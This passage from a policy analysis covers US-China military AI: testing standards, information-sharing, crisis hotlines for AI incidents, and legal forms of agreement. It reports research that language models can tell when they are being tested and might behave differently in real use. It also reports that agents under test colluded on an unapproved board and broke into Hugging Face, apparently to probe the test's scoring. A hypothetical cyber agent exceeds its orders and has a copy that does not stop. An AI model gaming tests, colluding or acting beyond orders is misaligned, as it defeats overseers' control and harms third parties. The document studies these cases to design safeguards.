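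An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. A paint pattern that fools the drone might turn up by chance on one ship in a million, so random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every ship. The 3/*n* rule therefore can't put a limit on failures that an enemy causes deliberately. Testers get better evidence by trying to make the drone fail, but that evidence depends on how inventive they are.

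A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. An ordinary image-recognition model may come to depend on some feature of the test range, such as the fresh paint on the navy's target boats. Language models raise a different problem because they can sometimes detect when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a language model controlled the drone, it might stay within its limits on a test range but exceed them on patrol. Testers can make trials more like real missions and compare the model's behaviour in both, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that it is being tested.

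### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries made much the same error as the imaginary drone when they shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. The Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory).

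US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the two losses amount to about 1 in every 20,000 flights. Anyone writing a test standard has to choose whether to count errors per flight, per engagement or per observation, because the same system can score well on one measure and badly on another.

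The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the theatre could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The panel also found that the operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, when crews have to let the machine act quickly. But in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriots engaged by more than 4,000 to 1.

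Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training had not included the warning. The crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board says the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also performed badly in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Register (2004) reported that the British investigation linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of this identification system and to an inexperienced American crew.

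More testing would probably not have saved the three airmen unless someone had acted on the results. A useful rule would therefore require a named official to respond to each serious fault before deployment by having it repaired, restricting how crews use the system, or warning them about it. The official shouldn't always have to withdraw the weapon, because a system with a serious fault can still protect people. The same Patriots defended troops against Iraqi missiles, which the Defense Science Board judged a substantial success.

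### Testing rules and capacity in 2025 and 2026

The United States publishes detailed testing rules. Besides the manual and the guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense has issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebooks give advice on testing during development, while the manual sets requirements for operational tests, which check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 adds a separate review for autonomous weapons.

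The rules have large gaps. The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intended to add both once it had mature procedures for testing them. The guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that take no physical action, so it would not cover software that only draws up target lists.

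The bigger problem is that too few people may remain to apply the rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he said that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons.

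Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that it had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists units that add up to 89. The same table shows that the office recovered a little, from 30 posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

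New AI systems may get the least attention. Military Times reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes. The GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes, though it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. Hegseth has defended the general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is reasonable when soldiers would otherwise have no weapon, but a patrol drone that misreads a Chinese ship also creates operational risk.

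Test ranges also limit what the Pentagon can test. In its fiscal 2025 review, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported gaps in the ability to test long-range attacks that several networked systems carry out together. AI systems are most likely to interact in unplanned ways during such attacks.

China has published far less. Its regulations on testing military equipment, which Xi signed as chairman of the Central Military Commission, took effect in February 2022. They require performance tests, operational tests and checks in service for new equipment, much like the American sequence. Public summaries of the regulations don't explain how to test AI, and China does not seem to have published anything comparable to the American manual. The PLA may have detailed unpublished rules.

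Chinese capacity is equally hard to judge. Stokes wrote in 2024 that the PLA lacked skilled people to operate AI systems and that poor cooperation within its bureaucracy could slow it down. He thought the Strategic Support Force controlled most of the PLA's resources for developing AI, but Beijing dissolved that service two months later. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training or testing AI.

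Chinese military writers have also complained about AI's reliability. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about how far commanders could trust AI and about shortages of good military data. Some of these experts may have been seeking money for their own research, and the articles predate the PLA's newest systems. Still, the articles suggest that Chinese engineers would recognise many of the problems described in the American guidebooks, which makes testing a realistic subject for talks.

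### What the two militaries could share

The two militaries could share five things, listed here from the easiest to the hardest.

| What they share | Safety gained | Help given to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary for tests | Small, but later steps depend on it | Almost none |
| Test procedures | Moderate, if the other side uses them | Small, especially if they are already public |
| Failure reports | High, if they explain the cause | Small for a general description, large for details of a weapon in use |
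| Joint tests on harmless tasks | Moderate | Some, because the skills also apply to weapons |
| Access to military systems | Potentially very high | Very large |

The two sides need to agree on vocabulary first because they can't compare test results without it. If the American navy counts failures per ship and the Chinese navy counts them per flight, their figures for identical drones could differ by a factor of 100. They could start by defining "trial", "failure", "independent" and "operator". The American manual already has a public glossary, and participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue know how to compare definitions.

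The United States would lose little by sharing test procedures, because it has already published many of them. A Chinese document-sharing site has a copy of the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems. China's procedures are still missing, so Washington could offer to explain how it uses its own documents in return for a Chinese document of similar detail.

Imbrie and Kania worry that sharing testing methods could help a rival field better weapons, and this is a serious concern. In peacetime, Americans are safer if a Chinese drone can tell a destroyer from a ferry, but in a war the same ability would help the drone sink the destroyer. Negotiators could reduce the problem by sharing tests of restraint before tests of performance. They could compare how they check that a drone obeys an order to return, stays inside a boundary, stops attacking when it loses contact, and asks a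 person when it is unsure. Sharing these checks wouldn't make the drone better at finding targets, but it might still help the other side militarily by making a commander more willing to deploy it.

Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS argue in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that Washington should encourage states to share ways of making AI-enabled weapons perform as designed, because accidents help nobody. But they propose close cooperation on testing only with allies. With China, they recommend narrower work on shared security risks, starting with human control of nuclear weapons.

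Sharing failure reports would do more for safety than sharing procedures, because each report describes a mistake that the other side could avoid. A report's usefulness and its risk both depend on how detailed it is. For example, another navy would know what to check if it read that an image-recognition model mistook civilian ships for warships when the sun was low, after engineers had retrained it. If the report also named the drone and gave the angle of the sun and the type of ship, that navy could learn how to hide from the drone.

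The Pentagon seems to be moving away from this kind of openness. On 30 July 2026 its test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said it did this because rivals could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Critics in Congress want the reports restored, and the law requires the office to publish them online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An administration that withholds these reports from the American public is unlikely to share similar ones with China.

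The Pentagon's worry applies to a series of vague reports as well as a single detailed one, because a reader could piece them together. A first exchange could therefore cover only faults that engineers have already fixed, after a delay of perhaps a year, and omit the weapon's name. Each side would report only the type of model, the general cause and the remedy. Either side could leave out its most embarrassing failures without the other noticing, so the exchange would be useful to engineers but a poor measure of good faith.

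Joint tests would let each side see how the other's engineers work. A suitable task would be finding people in the water after a shipwreck. Each team could run its own software on the same new set of images and exchange only the scores and the test plan. They would quickly learn whether they define failure the same way and whether their trials were independent. Similar software might also find a periscope or a small boat, so neither team should hand over its model or training data.

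Neither military should offer the other access to its working AI systems in a first agreement. Such access could settle questions that reports cannot, but it is the hardest thing to share. A visitor who can query a target-recognition model many times may learn how to fool it, and one who can copy it gains a weapon component. The owner might also show a cleaned-up version instead of the one it uses.

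### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from being armed without the right code. In a public speech in December 1962, John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described these locks and other American efforts to prevent unauthorised use. He and other officials wanted Moscow to adopt similar safeguards.

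Publicising the idea revealed little. The Soviet Union could learn that such locks were possible and why the Americans wanted them, but not how to build or defeat an American one. It later had its own locks, but its leaders had other reasons to control nuclear weapons tightly, so it is hard to know how much the American example mattered.

In the 1990s, China reportedly asked the United States for help with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because the technical details could reveal too much about weapon design. For military AI, the two countries could describe their safeguards without sharing such details. An American officer could explain that a drone that has lost contact needs a new human order before it attacks, and how testers check this, without showing the code.

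But a lock restrains its owner without making the bomb more powerful, whereas many AI tests improve both a weapon's safety and its aim. The precedent is therefore a much stronger argument for sharing tests of restraint than for sharing everything about testing.

### What American law allows

Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 limits military exchanges with China. The secretary of defense may not authorise an exchange or contact with the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. Several could cover AI testing: nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint warfighting experiments, other advanced capabilities, transfers of military technology, restricted information and access to Pentagon laboratories.

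The law allows some talks between the two militaries. It requires a judgement about risk, and the word "inappropriate" gives the secretary discretion in making it. Discussing vocabulary or a published guidebook should be easy to defend, because neither exposes anything new. An unpublished failure report would need careful review before release. Letting PLA engineers examine an American target-recognition model would almost certainly violate the law, and export controls on military technology would be another barrier.

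Congress made an exception for search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises. That is another reason to choose finding shipwreck survivors as the task for a joint test, although lawyers would have to decide whether comparing software counts as an exercise. A test that used only public images and no military laboratory would carry less legal risk.

Section 1201 applies to exchanges with the PLA that the secretary of defense authorises. It does not by itself stop scholars from comparing test methods in Track II talks, or Treasury officials from discussing commercial AI with Chinese civilians. Scholars could therefore do much of the early work on vocabulary. The two militaries would have to join eventually, because scholars rarely know how armed forces test secret systems.

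### Keeping commercial model tests separate

The two governments are already discussing a different kind of testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's speech in November 2026 was about testing advanced models before their release. His planned dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

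Before a commercial model is released, testers mostly check whether the public could use it to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it might act against its instructions. The model may have millions of users, who give it every kind of task. A navy tests its drone for one main task, knowing that trained operators will use it and an enemy will try to deceive it. A commercial model that passes its tests could still be very bad at recognising warships, and a navy might approve a drone without checking whether a criminal could misuse it.

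Commercial and military AI testing overlap when an armed force builds a system on a commercial language model. Methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test would then help both the company and the military. But the military would still have to test the whole system, including its sensors, operators and weapons, and retest it whenever the company updated the model.

The two governments could use the civilian exchange to agree on basic terms and statistical methods, since officials there can talk without revealing information about weapons. Military testing should still have its own clause, because otherwise either government could hold a meeting about chatbots and claim to have kept its promise on military testing. A short version of the clause might read: "Each side will explain to the other how it tests that military AI systems obey orders to stop, remain within set limits and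 return control to a person."

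## Setting up a crisis channel that gets answered

Even a drone that has passed every test may ignore an order to stop, and its government will want to explain this before the other side reacts. The United States and China already have hotlines for such emergencies, but several times American officials have called and nobody in Beijing would talk to them. Whoever drafts the rules has to work out why calls go unanswered and design a channel that is useful even when nobody picks up.

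### The lines that already exist

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) lists two publicly known crisis lines. One has connected the two countries' leaders since 1998, and the other, the Defense Telephone Link, has connected their militaries since 2008. In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities, and in September 2015 they added an annex on using the Defense Telephone Link in a military crisis. The notifications are voluntary, and the annex gave officers a procedure for calling but couldn't ensure that the other side would answer.

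After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

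That refusal came while the military hotline was suspended. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and agreed in November 2023 to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two militaries have used it little since.

The defence link has worked at least once. In October 2020 American officials learned that the PLA feared a surprise American attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly used the link to promise his Chinese counterpart a warning if an attack were coming.

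Beijing had an obvious interest in hearing Milley's reassurance, but in 1999, 2001 and 2023 it considered itself the injured party, and taking the call could have looked like accepting the American account. In 1999 Jiang wouldn't talk to Clinton even though Clinton was calling to apologise. A warning about a stray AI system resembles both situations, because it offers reassurance but may come just after an American system has damaged something Chinese.

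Bureaucracy is the other reason for silence. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own. Leaders could partly fix this by authorising a duty officer in advance to confirm that a message has arrived, but that would not help if the leaders wanted silence.

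### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

The two militaries are negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. They agreed in September 2026 to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported no signature and described progress as slow.

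This time, Washington seems to be causing the delay. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says Beijing is keen but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover. Neither government has made public what the procedures are, who could activate the channels or what duties each side would accept, according to Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*.

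The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, is the natural place to settle such details. China's defence ministry called this the fourth meeting (Global Times, 2026). The first took place by video in October 2020, according to a Pentagon release reproduced by Defense-Aerospace. The Pentagon describes the group as annual, so four meetings in six years is a poor record.

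At the first meeting, the two sides agreed that mechanisms for timely communication in a crisis were important, but the line did not stay open in 2022 and the balloon calls went unanswered in 2023. At the fourth meeting, they discussed "additional channels" and faster communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither government's account mentions AI. Beijing publicly confirmed the meeting ten days after it ended, which suggests that approving even an uncontroversial statement can take that long.

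The memorandum's scope matters because the existing forums suit accidents at sea and in the air. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. They could discuss a stray naval drone there, but an AI agent inside a command network is outside the subject of the talks. Drafters should therefore ask for one line in the memorandum saying that a military crisis may begin with an AI system, including one that operates only in computer networks.

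### How the AI incident channel fits in

The AI incident channel came out of the trade talks, not the working group. Bessent first proposed that it cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). By November he was describing notices of serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

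Limiting the channel to a country's own models would leave gaps. Officials might not count the software that steers a patrol drone as a model. A Chinese unit might use a model that an American company had released for anyone to download, and each government could then consider any incident the other's responsibility. A government that detects a strange intrusion may not know whose system caused it, so it would need to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings.

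It also matters who operates the channel, which neither government has announced. US Treasury officials may know nothing about a secret cyber operation that has gone wrong. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, whose formal responsibilities include AI, might not know either. A military duty officer could be the last to hear about an accident at a private AI company.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said international dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A channel that carries only warnings and questions should avoid that objection, but a joint body that judged whether a country had handled an incident properly might not.

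Jiang wants a dedicated US-China military hotline for AI incidents. Ruhl would accept either a new hotline or an agreement to discuss AI on existing ones, and would cover civilian as well as military AI systems. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would define types of incident, share information about risks, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt the Defense Telephone Link for incidents involving military AI in the physical world.

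The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, puts more weight on practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or stopping its escalation. Resilience is especially useful here because an AI incident might disable the network that officials would use to explain it.

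Civilian officials could run the AI incident channel while the two defence ministries add a written link to the Defense Telephone Link. Both channels should use the same form and incident numbers, and staff on either one should pass urgent messages to the other within minutes. This is more complicated than a single hotline, but a message that started in the wrong office would still get through.

### Who answers, and at what level

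Officials have sometimes been unsure where their own hotline ended. In June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a hotline message about the Middle East war, and it arrived at the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later recalled being surprised that the line did not end at the White House.

The military AI link should connect two operations centres that are staffed around the clock. The Pentagon already has one, the National Military Command Center. China could use either the Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the PLA's foreign contacts, or the Joint Staff Department, which is closer to operations. Both attended the first working group meeting in 2020, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the cooperation office met the Americans in November 2026. His office is a sensible place to negotiate the procedure, but warnings should go straight to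 the people watching Chinese forces and networks.

The duty officers should be able to send a first message and confirm receipt without asking for permission. A named senior official at each defence ministry would handle decisions, and the leaders' line would be kept for the most serious cases. For incidents at sea, regional commanders could also talk directly. General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, met Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command in Canada around the start of September, as command-level talks resumed after a two-year freeze. That meeting may make a first call between them easier.

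Leaders will be nervous about letting a duty officer contact a nuclear rival. They can limit the risk by restricting the officer to an agreed form that excludes threats, apologies and promises about future policy.

### Writing first, talking second

Messages travelled dangerously slowly between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis. One long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador's cables went by messenger to a telegraph office, and according to Ruhl, the ambassador worried that the messenger might stop on the way to chat with a girl. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone.

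A telephone would have been faster still, but planners on both sides wanted text. Leaders speaking through interpreters might mishear each other or say something rash. With text, each side could write in its own language and have its translators and advisers study the other's exact words. Text also left a record, so neither leader could easily deny what he had said.

President Lyndon Johnson used the line this way on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. American aircraft were flying towards the ship, and Soviet forces might have taken them for the start of an attack on Egypt. In a short message, Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to inform the other parties. The message explained activity that Soviet forces could see for themselves, and an AI incident message should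 do the same.

Writing and translating a text reply takes time, and an officer who doesn't understand a message can't interrupt to ask what it means. Readers also can't hear whether the sender is calm, frightened or evasive. Milley's promise in 2020 depended on his counterpart believing him, and hearing his voice may have helped.

The first message about an AI incident should therefore be written, followed by a call as soon as both sides have someone ready to talk. The two militaries could do most of the translation in advance by agreeing on a bilingual form in which an officer chooses from fixed phrases and adds only names, times and places. The form should avoid "SI", which the two governments use differently, and *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. "A software system acting outside its orders" is clumsy but harder to misread. AI could draft translations of any free text,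 but a person should check them before sending.

### Which events count, and what if nobody replies

If the two sides had to report every software error, staff would soon stop reading the messages. If they had to report only "serious" incidents, each could decide afterwards that its own had not been serious. A better rule would list events. One side would have to send an urgent message when one of its AI systems, without a human order or outside the limits of one, did any of the following:

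- It used a weapon against the other side or came close to doing so.
- It entered or disrupted the other side's military command, missile-warning or critical civilian networks.
- It lost contact with its operators while armed and near the other side's forces.

The duty would not cover spying or attacks that a person had ordered, since neither government would report those. Either side could also use the channel to ask about something it had detected. They could report less urgent incidents in a routine written notice within a few days.

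Acknowledgement should be separate from a reply. The receiving terminal could confirm delivery automatically within one minute, and a duty officer could confirm within five that a person had read the message. Within 30 minutes the officer would send one of three standard answers: "we are examining this", "we need more information" or "we also see this event". Sending one would not mean accepting the sender's explanation, so the officer would not need to wait for political leaders. A full answer would have no deadline, because one would probably fail in the cases Freeman describes.

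Drills show whether these times are realistic. American and Soviet operators tested their link every hour, often with passages from literature. The new link could run automatic tests just as often, a staffed test every day, and an unannounced drill with an invented incident every month. Each drill would measure how long a tired officer at three in the morning takes to find the right form and alert a commander. Every test message must be clearly marked as a test, or it could cause a false alarm, as a training exercise did on American warning computers in 1979.

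If nobody confirms receipt within five minutes, the sender should send the same text through the AI incident channel and the embassy, and call on the Defense Telephone Link. At least one route should use separate equipment in case the incident has damaged the main route. Commanders should also agree beforehand not to treat silence as proof of intent. Once both sides usually report accidents, an intrusion without a message will look deliberate, even though the side responsible may not have noticed it.

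### A stray AI agent, minute by minute

The times in the following scenario are assumed. A US military cyber unit sends an AI agent to trace criminals who stole files from an American weapons company. The criminals have been hiding behind a Chinese maintenance firm's computers. The agent follows their trail through the firm and, exceeding its orders, enters a network that carries radar data to a Chinese missile-warning centre.

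| Minute (assumed) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the radar network. |
| 3 | Its scanning overloads a router, and one radar's data stop reaching the warning centre. |
| 5 | Chinese operators notice the gap and find an intruder using servers they associate with the US military. |
| 7 | Monitoring software warns the American duty officer that the agent has left its permitted networks. |
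| 9 | The officer orders it to stop, but one copy of the agent doesn't confirm. |
| 12 | The officer sends the first message. |
| 13 | The Chinese terminal automatically confirms delivery. |
| 16 | A Chinese duty officer confirms having read it and alerts commanders. |
| 22 | The Chinese side asks how to recognise the missing copy. |
| 27 | The American side sends the addresses the copy is using. |
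| 35 | Chinese engineers isolate it and restore the radar data. |
| 45 | Senior defence officials talk by telephone. |

From minute 5 to minute 12, Chinese officers know about the intrusion but have no explanation from Washington. A hotline can't remove that gap, so the Chinese side needs other safeguards for those seven minutes, such as a rule that officers confirm an attack with separate sensors before reporting it.

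Small changes to the procedure would make the delay much longer. If the American officer had to spend 40 minutes getting approval from lawyers, an intelligence agency and the White House, the message would leave at minute 52. A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so by then Chinese leaders might already have had to decide what the gap in their radar coverage meant. The timing also depends on the monitoring software at minute 7, because the unit can't warn anybody about what its agents are doing if it isn't watching them.

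American intelligence officials would probably object to the message at minute 27, because the addresses could help China find other American operations. The unit could reduce that risk by giving each agent its own servers, so that exposing one agent's addresses would reveal little about the others. It would also help to agree in advance that sending a message is not an admission of legal responsibility, since lawyers might otherwise hold the message back.

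The message at minute 12 could look like this.

| Field | Entry in this scenario |
|---|---|
| Incident number and time | 001, with the time in UTC |
| Test or real event | Real event |
| Type of system | Software agent in a computer network |
| Time and location of the event | Entry about 12 minutes ago, at the network addresses listed below |
| Did a person order it? | No; the agent went beyond its orders |
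| Certainty | Confirmed from the operating unit's records |
| Current state | Most copies have stopped; one has not confirmed |
| What the sender is doing | Cutting the remaining copy's outside connections |
| What the receiver can check | Traffic from the listed servers should end within five minutes |
| Request | Isolate the affected equipment and report any further activity |
| Next message | Within 15 minutes, even if nothing has changed |
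| Sender | Duty officer's code and authentication |

The question about human orders needs three possible answers: "no", "yes, but the system exceeded its orders" and "we don't know yet". Officers who could report only an accident or an attack would wait until they were certain. Jiang wants his hotline to cover incidents that are still under investigation for much the same reason. If the officer in the example later learned that somebody had approved the entry after all, the next message would need to correct the earlier answer, even if that was embarrassing.

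### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the reporting rule is to write. During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

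METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

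| Possible rule | Would Washington have had to tell Beijing? |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving a country's own models | Probably, but "serious" has no definition |
| Incidents that could affect national security | Arguable, since the target was a private company |
| Incidents involving military AI | No, because a company was running the test |
| AI that acts outside its orders in the other country's protected networks | No, unless the agents also reached such a network in China |
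| AI that acts outside its orders in anybody's network | Yes |

The narrower rule about the other country's networks is better for urgent messages. Beijing did not need an urgent call about a break-in at an American company, and it could read about the case once Hugging Face disclosed it. But engineers in both countries should know about behaviour like 700 agents cooperating in an attack, so the case belongs in a routine notice.

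The delay is more worrying than the definition. If the agents had broken into a Chinese missile-warning network, Chinese officers might have spent more than a week looking at an American attack that nobody in Washington could explain. If the notification period began only when a country identified its own model, no message would have been required until 20 July. The period should begin when a company or military unit has good reason to suspect its system, and the country can say in its first message that the cause is unknown.

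For this to work, AI companies would also have to tell their own government about incidents quickly, because Washington can't alert Beijing to something it hasn't heard about. Each country would need a national contact that companies can reach at any hour, and a rule about which incidents they must report at once.

### Objections

The record supports sceptics who expect China not to answer the channel for political reasons. After the first working group meeting, Collin Koh of Nanyang Technological University warned in South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* that the group would work only with sustained commitment, free from political intrigue. Less than two years later, Beijing suspended the hotline. Godek and Elmgren argue that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But the maritime talks they use as a model also stopped,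 from August 2022 until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

A written link is less exposed to this problem because a message can be useful even if nobody replies. In 1999, Beijing received a written apology from Clinton while Jiang was still refusing to take his call. The memorandum could also state that tests and acknowledgements continue when either side suspends other talks. Neither government could enforce that, but with hourly tests each would learn within an hour, rather than during a crisis, that the other had switched the link off. A Chinese officer might still acknowledge a warning and then hesitate to pass it upwards. Only Chinese leaders can fix that, by making it safer for the officer to report bad news than to withhold it.

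Chinese officials object that a hotline encourages risk-taking. American officials say they have heard their Chinese counterparts compare it to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If the United States could use the hotline to explain away each accident, it might send more drones and AI agents closer to China. The comparison has some merit, and it applies to both countries.

A crisis channel would lose its benefit if it encouraged enough extra risk-taking. The risk from incidents is roughly their number multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Suppose there are 10 incidents a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a clash. If the channel halves that chance, the number of incidents would have to double to 20 before the risk returned to its original level. Nobody knows the real figures because, as Ruhl points out, governments keep most crisis communications secret and nobody can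 observe what would have happened without the hotlines. But if the number of incidents climbs quickly after the channel opens, officials should suspect that it is making commanders careless. A review after each incident, as Godek and Elmgren propose, would make it harder to give the same excuse every month.

The channel could also carry false messages. An outsider might forge one, or a government might falsely claim an accident to gain time for a real attack. Forgery is mainly a technical problem. The two sides can use dedicated equipment and codes, confirm important messages by a second route, and require a person to authorise every message so that no AI can send a warning by itself.

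Deliberate lies are harder to stop, so the receiver should treat a message as evidence, not proof. Suppose Chinese officers think there is a 20% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack. They expect an honest government to explain an accidental intrusion 90% of the time, and an attacker to send a false explanation 50% of the time. A message should lower their estimate only to about 12%, because an attacker might also have sent it.

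A claim the receiver can check is better evidence. Suppose the message says that traffic from certain servers will stop within five minutes, and it does. If this would happen in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 2%. These figures are invented. An attacker could also stop one agent to distract attention from another, so the form should never ask the receiver to lower its alert level, switch off its defences or stop looking for other intruders.

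## Choosing the legal form and checking compliance

The nuclear rule, the testing clause and the crisis procedure can go into separate documents. A more binding document usually takes longer to approve, and each government will want better evidence that the other is complying with it. That evidence is hard to get for software, so the choice of legal form depends partly on what each side could check.

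### Four forms of agreement

In parallel national statements, each government makes a promise in its own words. A joint political statement is a single text that both governments publish, but it is not legally binding. A military memorandum sets out procedures that the two defence ministries intend to follow and is usually not legally binding either. A treaty creates legal duties for both states.

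| Form | Who must approve it | How fast | How easily a government can drop it | Checking it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national statements | Each country's leader | Days if the policy exists, otherwise months | Very easily, by not repeating it | Almost none |
| Joint political statement | Both leaders, once officials agree on every word in two languages | Months | Easily, though the other side can point to a shared text | Little, if it asks for little |
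| Military memorandum | The defence ministries, with clearance from the White House and the Central Military Commission | Months to years | Easily, by suspending calls and meetings | Regular meetings to compare records |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of voting senators; the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress | Years | By formal notice, often of six months | Strong evidence of compliance if it limits weapons |

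The Shenzhen understanding doesn't yet count as parallel statements, because only one government has described its military clause.

Even a short statement can take a long time to negotiate. CNAS (2026) describes the Lima statement as the product of "a year of grinding diplomacy". A government can also quietly drop such a statement by leaving it out of the next readout, and the other side then has to guess whether the omission means anything. A joint statement could reduce this problem by setting an annual date for both governments to reaffirm it.

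In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies with the Senate's consent. A president can also make a binding executive agreement without a Senate vote, but an agreement that obliges the United States to limit its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way needs either the Senate's consent to a treaty or an act of Congress. A president could therefore probably use an executive agreement to accept rules on how drones operate near ships, but not to accept a ban on a class of drones. In China, the Standing Committee is unlikely to refuse a treaty that Xi wants.

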